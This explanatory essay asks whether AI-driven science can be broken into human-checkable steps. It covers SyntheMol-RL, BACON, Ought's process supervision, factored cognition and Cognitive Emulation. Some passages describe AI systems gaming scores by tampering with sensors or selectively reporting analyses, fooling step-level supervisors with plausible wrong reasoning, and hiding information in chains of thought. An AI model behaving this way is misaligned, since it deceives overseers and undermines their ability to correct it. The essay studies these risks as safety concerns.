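# Can scientific discovery be done in steps people understand, or does it need opaque, superhuman reasoning?

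## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now propose molecules, search for mathematical proofs and draft hypotheses, and researchers disagree about how far people can, or need to, follow the reasoning behind the results. Some think people can break scientific work into small steps and check each one, with machines doing much of the work. Others expect the hardest discoveries to come from reasoning that nobody can lay out beforehand and that machines will learn only through large-scale trial and error. The dispute involves old questions in the philosophy of science about where ideas come from and what justifies believing them. It also affects how developers should build and train AI systems.

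### An antibiotic without an explanation

In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a new antibiotic, synthecin, found through a computer search. They wanted a drug against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that infects wounds and has grown resistant to many existing drugs. They first tested some 10,700 compounds on it in the laboratory, and about 1,100 clearly inhibited its growth. They used these results to train a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would inhibit the bacterium. They trained another to predict how well a molecule dissolves in water.

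The program searched a space of 46 billion possible molecules, assembling each candidate from two or three building blocks that chemical suppliers sell, joined by well-tested reactions. At every step, another network estimated the value V of each available choice, meaning the score that molecules built from it were likely to earn. The program then picked a choice at random, with probability proportional to e^(V/τ). When τ is small, the program nearly always picks the choices with the highest values, and increasing τ makes the choices more equally likely. The predictors scored each finished molecule, and the program periodically used the accumulated scores to correct its estimates of V.

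Two versions of the program produced about 20,000 molecules in total. The team filtered these for predicted activity, novelty, variety and low toxicity, and a supplier could make 79 of those that passed. Thirteen of the 79 stopped the bacterium at low concentrations, while none of 44 molecules picked at random from the same chemical catalogues did. A manual search of the literature found no similar antibiotics for seven of the thirteen, including synthecin. Five mice with infected wounds received synthecin in a cream, and a day later their wounds had less than a hundredth as many bacteria as the wounds of five mice that received the cream alone.

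People can understand part of the search. Swanson and colleagues wrote the loop, and anybody can look up which blocks and which reaction make synthecin. It is much harder to say why the value network ranked those blocks highly. The team noticed that the program tended to settle on one promising block and vary the block paired with it, but only afterwards, from the molecules it had produced.

Checking the result takes none of that knowledge. The bacterial counts stand whatever process suggested the molecule.

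Nobody yet knows why synthecin works. According to BioTechniques' *Generating novel antibiotic candidates with SyntheMol-RL*, the team still has to find out how the drug inhibits bacteria, which Jonathan Stokes, one of the team's senior members, called a key step in determining its safety. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and still prescribe lithium that way. They propose entering such findings in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood. When a result isn't understood, a mistake can also go unnoticed. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, a 2025 paper, reproduces a case in which a network predicted the paths of planets with high accuracy, although the forces it had learned differed from Newton's.

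### Language models, rewards and black boxes

SyntheMol-RL handles only molecules, but much of the dispute concerns a more general kind of program, the language model. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Developers run it on an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. To produce text, the program picks a probable fragment, adds it to the end and repeats.

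Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In the antibiotic search, the reward was the predicted quality of the finished molecule. For a language model, it might be a point for each mathematics problem with a correct final answer. The model generates many attempts, a program marks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of text that tended to lead to correct ones. In the simplest version, the program doesn't mark the steps leading to the answer.

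Those lines make up the chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer. In it, the model may try one approach, drop it and start another, and a competent person can often read it like a colleague's rough notes. But a readable chain of thought may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does.

The "black box" in this dispute is a neural network's computation. The network's developer can inspect every weight in it, but Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, explains why that is not enough to understand it. In an ordinary linear regression, each number has a meaning that a reader can see directly, such as how much a crop yield rises for each extra unit of fertiliser. A deep neural network develops its own procedure for turning inputs into outputs during training, and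 its weights do not in general translate into statements about the thing under study. People can see the input and output, and recompute every multiplication in between, without being able to explain why this input leads to that output.

Large models are hard to understand partly because of their size, but small ones can be opaque too. The value network behind synthecin took in 200 computed chemical features for each building block and passed them through a single hidden layer, so it was tiny compared with a language model. A chemist reading its weights would still struggle to say what it had learned about antibiotics.

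### Process and outcome

Even if nobody can read the inside of a network, people can still decide how much work to give any one network and what to train it on. Ought, a non-profit research lab that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, describes this choice as a spectrum in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. At one end are process-based systems, which people build from task steps they understand, supervising each step of the reasoning. At the other end are outcome-based systems, which developers train end to end and judge only by their final results.

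Ought's examples of trust in a process come mostly from outside AI. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had unfolded in space because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Similarly, someone reviewing the medical literature to learn whether iron supplements would help can fix the exact question, collect candidate studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on a similar population, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. Their confidence in the conclusion comes from these steps, so they don't need to know the right answer beforehand.

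MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, belongs at the outcome end. It reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without studying human games or being given the rules. One of its networks encodes the position, another predicts how a move will change it, and a third estimates who is winning and what to play. Having these separate parts does not make MuZero process-based, because training adjusts all three together so that the program wins. The part that resembles a model of the game therefore need not represent the game in any way a person would recognise.

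Most real systems fall somewhere between the two extremes. People might lay out the stages of a question-answering system (write a search query, pull out the relevant passages, summarise them) and then let the system learn which queries to write from ratings of its final answers. SyntheMol-RL's designers likewise gave every stage a clear job, then trained the choice of building blocks on scores. Ought concedes that no neural network is entirely process-based, since training always shapes the inner layers to suit the performance of the whole. But designers can control how large a task each opaque component performs. Ought wants those tasks to be small, partly because many important questions offer no outcome to train on, and partly because a capable system might learn to game whatever measure its trainers use.

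### Finding an idea and justifying it

People have long trusted results because of the steps that led to them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon, Descartes and Newton claimed to have step-by-step procedures for generating new truths, and they thought the strongest justification for a claim was that the correct method had produced it. By the middle of the nineteenth century, this was giving way to a looser practice in which scientists guess first and test afterwards. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that discovery begins with "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*). He thought the mind had to be ready for the happy thought and that hard work on the facts had to follow, but he denied that anyone could teach the thought itself.

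Twentieth-century philosophers turned this into a strict distinction. Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that how someone comes up with an idea is a question for psychology, while logic deals only with whether the idea stands up to tests. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach named the two sides the context of discovery, in which people arrive at ideas, and the context of justification, in which they defend them. He later wrote, in a passage that the Newsletter of Phenomenology quotes, that no logical rules exist from which one could build a "discovery machine" to replace the genius. Trained neural networks do little to contradict this claim, because nobody writes down the rules they follow.

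Reichenbach's own version was subtler than the slogan. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, describes it as separating the actual development of theories from their rational reconstruction, an orderly version that someone can assess as an argument. A chain of thought could be useful as a reconstruction even if it were a poor record of how a model reached its result. For example, if a mathematician checks a network's written proof line by line and finds it valid, the theorem is justified regardless of how the network produced the proof.

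Duede applies the distinction to AI. He argues that opacity is a serious problem when a network's output is itself the claim that needs defending, as when a doctor acts on a network's diagnosis with no other evidence. In his view, it does no harm when the output only points researchers towards something they then establish by other means. Synthecin is an example of the second case, because the evidence for it comes from tests on bacteria and mice, not from the score that picked it out. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a 2026 paper, adds that nobody can extract a full train of thought from a human brain either, although scientists can at least question a colleague and hold her to account.

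The two contexts are harder to separate in practice. *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a 2025 reply to Duede, argues that scientists must judge when a model's output is reliable enough to guide further work, and that this judgement already mixes discovery with justification. The antibiotic search supports this objection. Scientists relied largely on opaque predictions to choose a few dozen of some 20,000 molecules for laboratory testing, and they did not test the rest. The model may have missed good drugs among the untested molecules, and the successful tests on synthecin would not reveal this.

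### Four claims that come apart

People who say that science can proceed in understandable steps may mean any of several things. The weakest claim is that the work can be divided into steps, which could be true even if every step is opaque. For example, Ought cites researcher Eric Drexler's proposal for an economy of AI services, each with a well-defined role in the whole and each trained on outcomes.

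A stronger claim is that people can follow every step. "Rank these 139,000 building blocks by promise" is a clear instruction, and a person can see why the search needs it, but nobody could confirm the ranking by reading it. One of the main disagreements between the two camps is whether a skilled designer could always keep dividing such a step until each part was small enough for a person to follow.

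Even then, a person might understand each step but not the search as a whole. Duede mentions random forests, a statistical method that pools many small decision trees. A reader can in principle decipher every relation inside a random forest, but its overall logic is too complex to take in. Formal mathematics gives a clearer example. *NOVA*, a 2026 paper, describes systems in which a language model writes candidate proofs and a proof checker tests them mechanically. A reader could go through an accepted proof line by line, agree with all of it, and never learn why that approach was worth trying.

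The remaining claim, that developers can avoid training on outcomes, is about how a system is trained, not directly about whether people can understand it. A model trained only to imitate human-written steps is never rewarded for getting research results, but its internal workings are still opaque. And a system trained purely on outcomes may produce something that people come to understand well, as will happen with synthecin if the studies of its mechanism succeed.

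The main positions accept different combinations of these claims. Advocates of readable steps, such as Ought, accept all four for most of the work that matters and tolerate a little outcome training for the rest. Their opponents think frontier research needs reasoning nobody can specify in advance, so dividing the work beforehand fails and machines will acquire such reasoning only through opaque training on outcomes. This is a prediction about what works, and someone can accept it while thinking such training too dangerous to carry out. Those who side with Duede can accept an opaque search and training on outcomes, provided people can justify the result independently. A fourth group doubts that anyone can score a deep change of theory when it first appears, in which case neither outcome training nor independent checking would have a standard to use. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*,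 a 2026 survey, that doubt applies to most scientific hypotheses, because people still have to judge whether an idea is new and whether it matters, but not to mathematical constructions, which either have the required property or lack it.

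## The case that discovery is ordinary problem solving

Popper wrote, in a passage that Mabsout quotes, that there is no "logical method of having ideas". Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, disagreed. He began *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) by remarking that Popper had oddly called his book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* and then, less than a tenth of the way through, denied that any such logic exists. Simon believed that scientists make discoveries with the same mental processes that people use on puzzles. He therefore concluded, in a later paper quoted in Mind Hacks' *The scientist as problem solver* (2015), that discovery needs no separate theory.

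### Search with rules of thumb

Simon pictured a problem as a space of possibilities, some of which are solutions. In the search for a law that connects two measured quantities, the space contains every formula that uses them. Nobody could try every formula, so the searcher needs a way to choose which to try next.

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, describe three general ways of searching. In generate-and-test, one process produces candidates and another checks them. Heuristic search alters old candidates to make new ones, using the results of earlier attempts to choose a promising direction. Means-ends analysis compares a candidate with the goal, finds a difference and picks a change likely to reduce it. Simon and colleagues call these weak methods because they work in almost any field but use little knowledge of it. Experts on familiar problems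 have strong methods, tailored to the subject, and hardly need to search.

At the frontier nobody has strong methods yet. Simon and colleagues therefore think that revolutionary science resembles a novice's work, full of trial and error and backtracking, while routine science resembles an expert's. They grant that, unlike a puzzle, science involves many people over many years and often has vague goals. Darwin's goal, for example, was hardly more definite than finding some order in the data on living things and fossils. But people solve complex problems by breaking them into simpler ones, and Simon and colleagues argue that in science these simpler problems are ordinary.

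Even if discovery is ordinary problem solving by heuristic search, people may not be able to follow the search. Simon's examples were programs whose rules of thumb a person could write on a page. The program that found synthecin also used heuristic search, but its preferences came from a trained network, and nobody can read them as reasons.

### How BACON found Kepler's third law

The best known of these programs is BACON, which Pat Langley began and then developed with Simon and Gary Bradshaw. It applies if-then rules to a table of measurements. If every value in a column is the same, the program records a law. If two columns rise together, it computes their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. The results form a new column, which the program treats like a measured one.

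Kepler's third law, published in 1619, relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The figures below are modern, like those Wolfram (2019) retrieves for the whole solar system in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law*. D is in multiples of the Earth's distance and P is in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
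| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

Neither D nor P is constant, but they rise together, so BACON divides one by the other. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies these two columns and gets D²/P. That isn't constant either. It rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies again:

(D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P²

The last column is the same for all three planets, apart from rounding. In these units the law is P² = D³, so a planet at four times the Earth's distance from the Sun would take eight years to complete an orbit.

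The program needed only three new columns, and a reader can see why it computed each one. But a person had to decide how close two numbers must be to count as equal. With these rounded figures, the program would have to treat 0.998 and 1.001 as equal.

When there are more than two quantities, the program holds some fixed at first and then varies them one at a time. For a gas, it first varies the pressure p at one temperature T and finds that pressure times volume, pV, stays constant. It then repeats this at other temperatures and treats the resulting constants as a new column of data, from which it finds that pV/T is constant. Varying the amount of gas, n, in the same way shows that pV/nT is constant, which is the ideal gas law.

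BACON.4, the version that Simon and colleagues describe, could also introduce a quantity that nobody had measured. In their example, two blocks joined by a stretched spring are released, and the program receives only the blocks' names and accelerations. When it pairs block A with B, C, D and E, the ratios of the accelerations are 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80, and it stores each ratio as a property of the second block. When it pairs block B with C, D and E, the ratios are 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50, which are the stored values for C, D and E divided by B's 1.20. One number for each block therefore accounts for every pair, and physicists call that number mass.

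The same few rules led the program to versions of Ohm's law of electric current, Black's law of heat and several laws of nineteenth-century chemistry, all of which were already known. Simon and colleagues concede that, until such a program finds something substantial and wholly new, critics can say that its programmers supplied the knowledge. They know of no formal way to settle that charge, so they could only inspect the program for rules contrived to produce a particular law, and they judged it reasonably free of them.

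They also cited Douglas Lenat's program AM as an example of research with a vague goal. AM began with about 115 concepts from elementary set theory and hundreds of rules for altering concepts and scoring how interesting they were. If examples of a concept were too easy to find, AM narrowed the concept, and if they were too hard to find, AM broadened it. After about an hour of computing, it had reached whole numbers, arithmetic and prime numbers. It had also conjectured that every even number is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM could not prove anything, and Lenat supplied its criteria for what was interesting. Still, it reached ideas mathematicians recognised without being given a definite target.

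People can also use methods like BACON's. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They mainly tried out possible functions, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. The experiment is good evidence that fitting this law takes no rare gift, but weaker evidence about how Kepler came to look for it, because the participants, like the program, started with two columns of numbers and the information that some function connected them.

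### KEKADA and the surprise in Krebs's experiments

BACON leaves the choice of experiments largely to others, and that choice is much of the work in a laboratory. Kulkarni and Simon, in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, describe KEKADA, a program that can carry out a complex series of experiments on problems from the history of science. Its best-known case is the work of the biochemist Hans Krebs, who discovered with Kurt Henseleit in 1932 how the body makes urea to get rid of surplus nitrogen.

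Krebs was studying which substances help living tissue turn ammonia into urea. When he added a little ornithine, an amino acid, to the ammonia, the amount of urea surprised him. The reactions turned out to form a cycle. Ornithine takes up nitrogen and carbon in a series of reactions and becomes another amino acid, arginine, which then splits into urea and ornithine. Because the ornithine can be reused, a small amount can help make a great deal of urea.

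In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), Simon attributes Krebs's next moves to a "surprise heuristic" that he also finds in the work of Faraday, the Curies and Fleming. The scientist first works out how far the surprising effect extends, then looks for its mechanism. KEKADA has rules of this kind. After an unexpected result, it sets itself a new problem, chooses further experiments and forms explanations. Kulkarni and Simon compared its behaviour with Krebs's research, as recorded in his notebooks and interviews, and found that the program proceeded in much the same way.

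This makes an apparently lucky discovery look more orderly. The surprising measurement came from an accident, but ordinary rules could guide the work that followed. As Simon points out, a surprise also requires an expectation. An expectation requires knowledge, which people gave KEKADA. Kulkarni and Simon also knew what Krebs had discovered when they wrote the program. The close match shows that a modest set of rules is enough to retrace his path. It is harder to say whether the same rules would have found that path in 1932, among all the others a biochemist might have taken. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science considers the earliest computer models of discovery too simple to capture the gist of it, and notes that the historian Frederic Holmes, Simon and Gerd Graßhoff each investigated this case independently.

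### The objection about representation

Critics of BACON mostly accept that it can find a formula in a table, but they argue that making the table was the hard part. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that much AI research skips what they call high-level perception, in which people turn raw information into a useful description of a situation. Kepler had many kinds of data and could have interpreted them in many ways. In a passage that Harkness quotes in *Salient Sentence Summary*, Chalmers and his co-authors accuse BACON's designers of unintended hindsight for giving the program only the quantities that later turned out to matter.

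Even a table of planetary distances depends on theory. Astronomers of Kepler's time saw planets as points moving across the sky and could not measure how far away they were. As the title of *The Use of Hypotheses in Determining Distances* suggests, they needed assumptions about how the planets were arranged, such as Copernicus's hypothesis that they go round the Sun. According to *Whewell on Kepler on the Orbit of Mars*, Whewell similarly thought that any competent astronomer could generalise from the facts, but that inventing the right concepts to describe them took rare talent.

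The law of refraction, which describes how light bends as it passes from one material into another, is an even clearer example. It states that the ratio between the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction is constant. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, found that BACON.4's table already contained the sines, so the program only had to divide one column by another. A later version received lengths from a right-angled triangle instead, but the sine of an angle is the ratio of two such lengths.

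Heeffer then asked what BACON would have found in the data that scholars actually had. For centuries their main source was a table by Ptolemy, in which light entering water at 10, 20 and 30 degrees bends to 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before, all the way to 80 degrees. The figures fit the formula r = 0.825i − 0.0025i² exactly, where i is the angle of entry and r is the angle in the water, so somebody had evidently smoothed them to fit a pattern. A program that looks for regularities in this table would find that formula instead of the law of refraction.

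Heeffer also doubts that Kepler found his third law by studying columns of figures. Kepler had worked on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations for 17 years when the idea came to him on 8 March 1618. He rejected it after making a mistake in the calculation, then returned to it successfully on 15 May. He believed that God had ordered the planets by geometry and musical harmony, and he often started with a proportion and then compared it with the observations, which is the reverse of BACON's procedure. But Heeffer admits that nobody knows exactly how Kepler came to this idea, so his conclusion that it did not come from the data is stronger than his evidence.

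Heeffer's better-documented example supports Simon's general picture of discovery as search. When Kepler studied refraction, he drew a diagram of the light's path and tried eleven ratios of lengths, one after another, rejecting each by geometry or by comparison with observations. He missed the right ratio, which was in the same diagram. Kepler was searching a space of possibilities, but that space came from a diagram he had designed for the purpose. Heeffer accepts Simon's general picture but rejects the idea that induction from tables is the decisive creative step.

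BACON's designers could answer that they never claimed so much for it. In their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow guessed that finding laws in data might take 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. The program also doesn't always need perfectly chosen columns. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that an earlier version could identify irrelevant variables and ignore them. In the blocks example, a later version added a useful variable of its own, though with help from people, who told it that any block could take either place in a pair.

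Simon's broader reply was to treat the choice of representation as another search. In his 1995 paper, he describes scientists as searching among possible observations, hypotheses, instruments and ways of representing the problem, and he agrees that many of the greatest discoveries had to wait for a good representation, such as differential equations. This reply keeps the thesis consistent but is largely undemonstrated. BACON and KEKADA show in detail how a search through formulas or experiments might go, but neither comes near to inventing differential equations. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), objected more generally that Simon's claims about how discovery happens lacked evidence and neglected its social side.

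Chalmers and his colleagues would also reject Simon's division of the work. They argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, so adding a module to prepare BACON's tables wouldn't fix the program. For example, a researcher may notice which facts matter only while trying out a theory, and then describe the situation differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to split science into stages and give each to a different worker. But their argument doesn't show that machines can't make discoveries. Chalmers and his colleagues offer their own computer model, which builds its description of a situation while it looks for analogies.

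### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is the current name for the search for an explicit formula that fits a set of data. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer fits the numbers in it. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. A common version starts with many random formulas built from the variables, some constants and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and taking a sine. The program scores each formula by how badly it misses the data and adds a penalty for length. It keeps the better formulas, changes parts of them or swaps parts between them, and repeats the process many times.

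The penalty for length matters because many formulas can fit the same points. BACON's first version found Kepler's law from three invented planets, at distances 1, 4 and 9 with periods 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer showed that another formula fits them perfectly:

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10

Heeffer suspected that BACON missed his formula because the designers had written the rules with Kepler's law in mind. But a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit any three such points, so a perfect fit means little. A program that penalises long formulas would prefer Kepler's law, P = D^1.5. More data would also rule out Heeffer's formula, which gives Mercury a slightly negative year.

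Symbolic regression also answers part of the complaint about refraction. If the program has accurate angles and can use sines, it can find the law without anyone preparing a column of sines. But someone must still include sine in the list of operations, and Ptolemy's smoothed table would mislead a modern program as badly as it would have misled BACON.

The objection about representation still largely holds, because the standard method starts with variables that people have chosen and measured. Researchers can leave more of that choice to the machine by training a neural network on rawer data and then extracting formulas from it. The planetary network that learned forces unlike Newton's shows how this can go wrong. Heeffer's Dutch article *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen* also uses BACON's limitations to argue for more modest expectations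 of neural networks that look for laws in large databases.

Another approach is to let a language model propose the formulas. It can use general knowledge to suggest which quantities might matter, which BACON could not do. But a language model has probably read about Kepler's third law many times, so people may have supplied the answer through its training text, as they were suspected of doing in other ways with BACON. A convincing test would use a law that appears nowhere in the model's training text and start from records in which nobody had already picked out the relevant quantities.

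## The case for building AI science from readable steps

People could read BACON's rules because people had written them all, but the program knew almost nothing about the world. Language models can draw on much of what scientists have published, though nobody can read the rules they follow. Some AI researchers want to combine BACON's readable steps with a language model's knowledge. People would lay out the steps of an investigation, give language models small pieces of the work and check the pieces. The researchers expect such systems to be safer and to help with questions that other kinds of AI handle badly.

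### Questions whose answers come too late

Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools by dating the layer of sediment around them, using iron-bearing minerals that record the polarity of the Earth's magnetic field when the layer formed. Nobody will ever observe whether the estimate is right. Ought gives this as one of its examples of trust in a process.

Training on outcomes requires a score, and some scores take a long time to arrive. A system that predicts events 30 minutes ahead can compare thousands of predictions with the facts every day, but one that predicts events 30 years ahead would wait 30 years for its first correction. Ought lists policy decisions, theoretical research and forecasts over decades, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines, among the tasks that are slow to score. Developers can quickly score how well a system keeps people watching videos, persuades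 them in short conversations or designs toxic molecules. If developers only know how to train on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks like these. Ought wants to divide the slow tasks into short ones that a person can judge today.

Ought imagines an AI system that advises a business. Developers could train it on financial returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could have a human supervisor use other AI tools to examine the options thoroughly, and train the system to imitate the decisions that look good to the supervisor before the returns are known.

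Ought's other argument is that capable systems will learn to game their scores. A score is a substitute for what people want, and the easiest way to raise it may be to tamper with a sensor or corrupt the institution that does the scoring. In science, a system rewarded for statistically significant results might learn to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Ought fears that much more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe this way. In a process-based system, designers judge each part by how well it does its own job, so no part is rewarded for inflating the final score. Keeping each opaque part small also limits how much knowledge can be hidden inside it. Ought's worst case is a model that has in effect developed new branches of science that people can't follow.

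But a system can also game a supervisor's judgement of each step. If she rewards reasoning that looks sound, the system may learn to produce reasoning that looks sound but is wrong. Judging steps therefore protects against gaming only if each step is small enough for her to tell the difference.

### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the hope that people can answer a hard question by dividing the thinking into many small, mostly independent pieces of work, each done with limited context. Ought gives Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jon Uesato most of the credit for any new ideas in its approach.

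In Christiano's scheme, a worker, who may be a person or a language model, receives a question and has perhaps fifteen minutes to answer it. If that is too little time, the worker writes simpler questions and passes each to another worker, who sees only that question and any text attached to it. The scheme is recursive, so those workers can divide their questions in the same way. Each worker combines the answers they get back into an answer to their own question. Nobody has to plan all the divisions in advance, because deciding how to divide a question is itself a small task that a worker can do.

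Suppose that an invented trial gave 1,000 people a new drug and another 1,000 a dummy pill, and that 40 people in the drug group and 60 in the other group had heart attacks. Someone wants to know whether to trust the result. The worker at the top might ask:

- Did chance alone decide who received the drug?
- How often would a useless drug produce a gap this large?
- Did enough people leave the trial to change the result?
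- Did the researchers decide to count heart attacks before they saw the data?

The question about a useless drug needs only the four numbers above. A standard calculation shows that a gap this large, in either direction, would appear in about 4 percent of trials of a useless drug. The worker who looks into departures finds that 30 people left the drug group and 10 left the other. Twenty unrecorded heart attacks among those 30 people would erase the drug's apparent benefit, so she asks another worker why they left. He reads the clinic's notes and reports that 26 of the 30 developed a rash in the first week. She has no reason to think people with a rash are especially prone to heart attacks, so she answers that the departures probably don't explain the result.

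A person can check each of these answers by reading a short question and the relevant passage. People can also train a model on many such questions, by writing good answers or grading the model's answers, without knowing whether the drug works. Christiano proposed repeating this training in rounds, which he calls iterated amplification. In each round, a person who can consult many copies of a model answers harder questions than she could alone, and her answers help train the next model.

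The number of workers grows quickly. If everyone asks five questions and the division continues for four levels below the top, the scheme needs 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 workers. At fifteen minutes each, they do about 195 hours of work, though nobody sees more than a small part of it. Errors can also accumulate. If the final answer required all 781 pieces to be correct, and each independently had a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance of success would be 0.99^781, or about 0.04 percent. To work, the scheme therefore has to either catch mistakes, for example by giving the same question to several workers, or divide questions so that most single errors do little harm.

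Ought applied its approach to literature reviews, and this work led to Elicit. Reviews suit the method unusually well because researchers already have explicit standards for finding studies and judging their quality.

### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture, a London company founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, proposed a stricter design in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They would follow the same logical steps as human thought without simulating the brain. Any part could be a neural network or an ordinary program, as long as it does what a person's reasoning would do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

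Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when it works but nobody understands how. It accepts that useful systems will need some Magic, but wants designers to use as little as possible and to record where and why they used it. It compares this to Rust, a programming language that normally prevents certain memory errors. Programmers who need to bypass the protection must mark that code "unsafe", which shows where to look for such errors. In the antibiotic search, a designer following this rule would mark the networks that scored molecules and building blocks, and leave the chemical reactions unmarked.

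Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes training language models for narrow, predictable tasks and using them sparingly, inside procedures that users can read and edit. A person would stay in charge. Conjecture rules out autonomous agents, ever-larger general models and training a whole system end to end. It expects the result to be less powerful than a superintelligent system and considers this an advantage, because people have long experience of what human-level abilities can do and how they go wrong.

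The proposal concedes that much of human intuition is also Magic at present. A strong chess player may see a good move at once and be unable to explain fully how she found it. An emulation of her play would need a part that does the same, and nobody knows how to write one. Developers could train a network to imitate her choices, but it would supply the moves without the reasons. Developers could probably shrink this opaque part only as fast as people came to understand their own thinking. This matters for science if researchers choose their problems and hypotheses partly by intuition.

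In *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, three readers of the proposal asked for an example of a powerful system that people understand, an experiment that would belong to the programme, and an account of how Conjecture would minimise Magic. They also doubted that understanding a system now would reveal what it could do later, noting that a complete understanding of a two-year-old's brain would not necessarily let anyone predict what that person could do at thirty. Someone replied, promising a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A later comment asking whether it was still coming received no answer in that discussion.

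Speed creates another difficulty. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* asks whether a system still has human-level ability if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours, or quickly absorbs a large body of scientific knowledge. Such a system might reason in a human way at every step and still produce far more than people could read. A supervisor who spent two minutes on each of the 781 answers in the earlier example would need 26 hours. In practice she would read a sample, leave the rest to other machines, and then have to decide whether to trust those machines.

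In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for building what it called "Cognitive Software". Its research page, *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems*, still names Cognitive Emulation as the focus of its agenda. Neither of the 2023 documents reports an experiment, so they give reasons to want such a system but don't show that it could do difficult research.

### The pull of end-to-end training

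Conjecture admits that its path to general AI is slower, and its chess example shows why developers might not take it. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed a lot of specialised human work. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and Conjecture concedes that it was much stronger and in some sense simpler. This is a clear case in which training worked better than knowledge people had built in by hand. It doesn't test Cognitive Emulation directly, though, because Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions and so didn't play for human reasons either.

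Ought acknowledges the same pattern in other fields. Programs for recognising images and processing language once had many separate, designed stages, but end-to-end training replaced them. Ought calls this a "bitter lesson" and says nobody knows how to make the structured versions competitive on standard tests.

A process-based system could also gradually become an outcome-based one. Its developers might start with meaningful parts, then adjust them all together to improve the system's measured performance. As performance improves, the parts may slowly stop doing their intended tasks. For example, the part of a literature-review system that is supposed to extract relevant passages might learn to select misleading ones, because they lead the next part to write summaries that users rate highly.

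Ought hopes that an advanced process-based system could resist this. One part would propose changes and explain them, and another would reject any change that left a part without a clear job of its own. Ought concedes that this works only if there is a fairly sharp line between parts with clear jobs and parts without them. One reader of its post asked why people under strong pressure to improve the system's final score would include such a rule. That reader thought low cost was a better reason to expect modular systems. For example, a company that makes robot arms might spend much less by connecting a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose movement network than by training a new network for the whole job. The connection between the two networks would be readable, but both could still be opaque inside.

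Another reader questioned whether modular systems are easier to check. Someone who knows what a network was trained to achieve, and in what environment, may be better able to predict its failures than the failures of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. On this view, people should focus their limited attention on specifying the outcome they want. This is persuasive when somebody can specify and measure the outcome, such as whether a molecule stops bacteria from growing. It doesn't help with a theory or a 30-year forecast, the cases where Ought most wants readable steps.

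### Whether readable reasoning needs reinforcement learning

A language model that writes a chain of thought produces readable steps that nobody had to design. Researchers disagree about how to train such a model. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from about two years after ChatGPT's release, argues for sticking to models trained mainly to predict text. Developers could still connect many calls to a model to solve harder problems. Each call would only produce a plausible, readable continuation. Because the model learned by imitating human writing, its training would put little pressure on it to exceed human ability.

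The post accepts milder training that makes a model more helpful but objects to open-ended reinforcement learning, in which developers make a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. Because the reward depends on the result of the chain of thought, the model may learn to write text that looks logical but also carries hidden information useful to the model. It also learns to plan ahead, and the reward does not limit its planning to human level.

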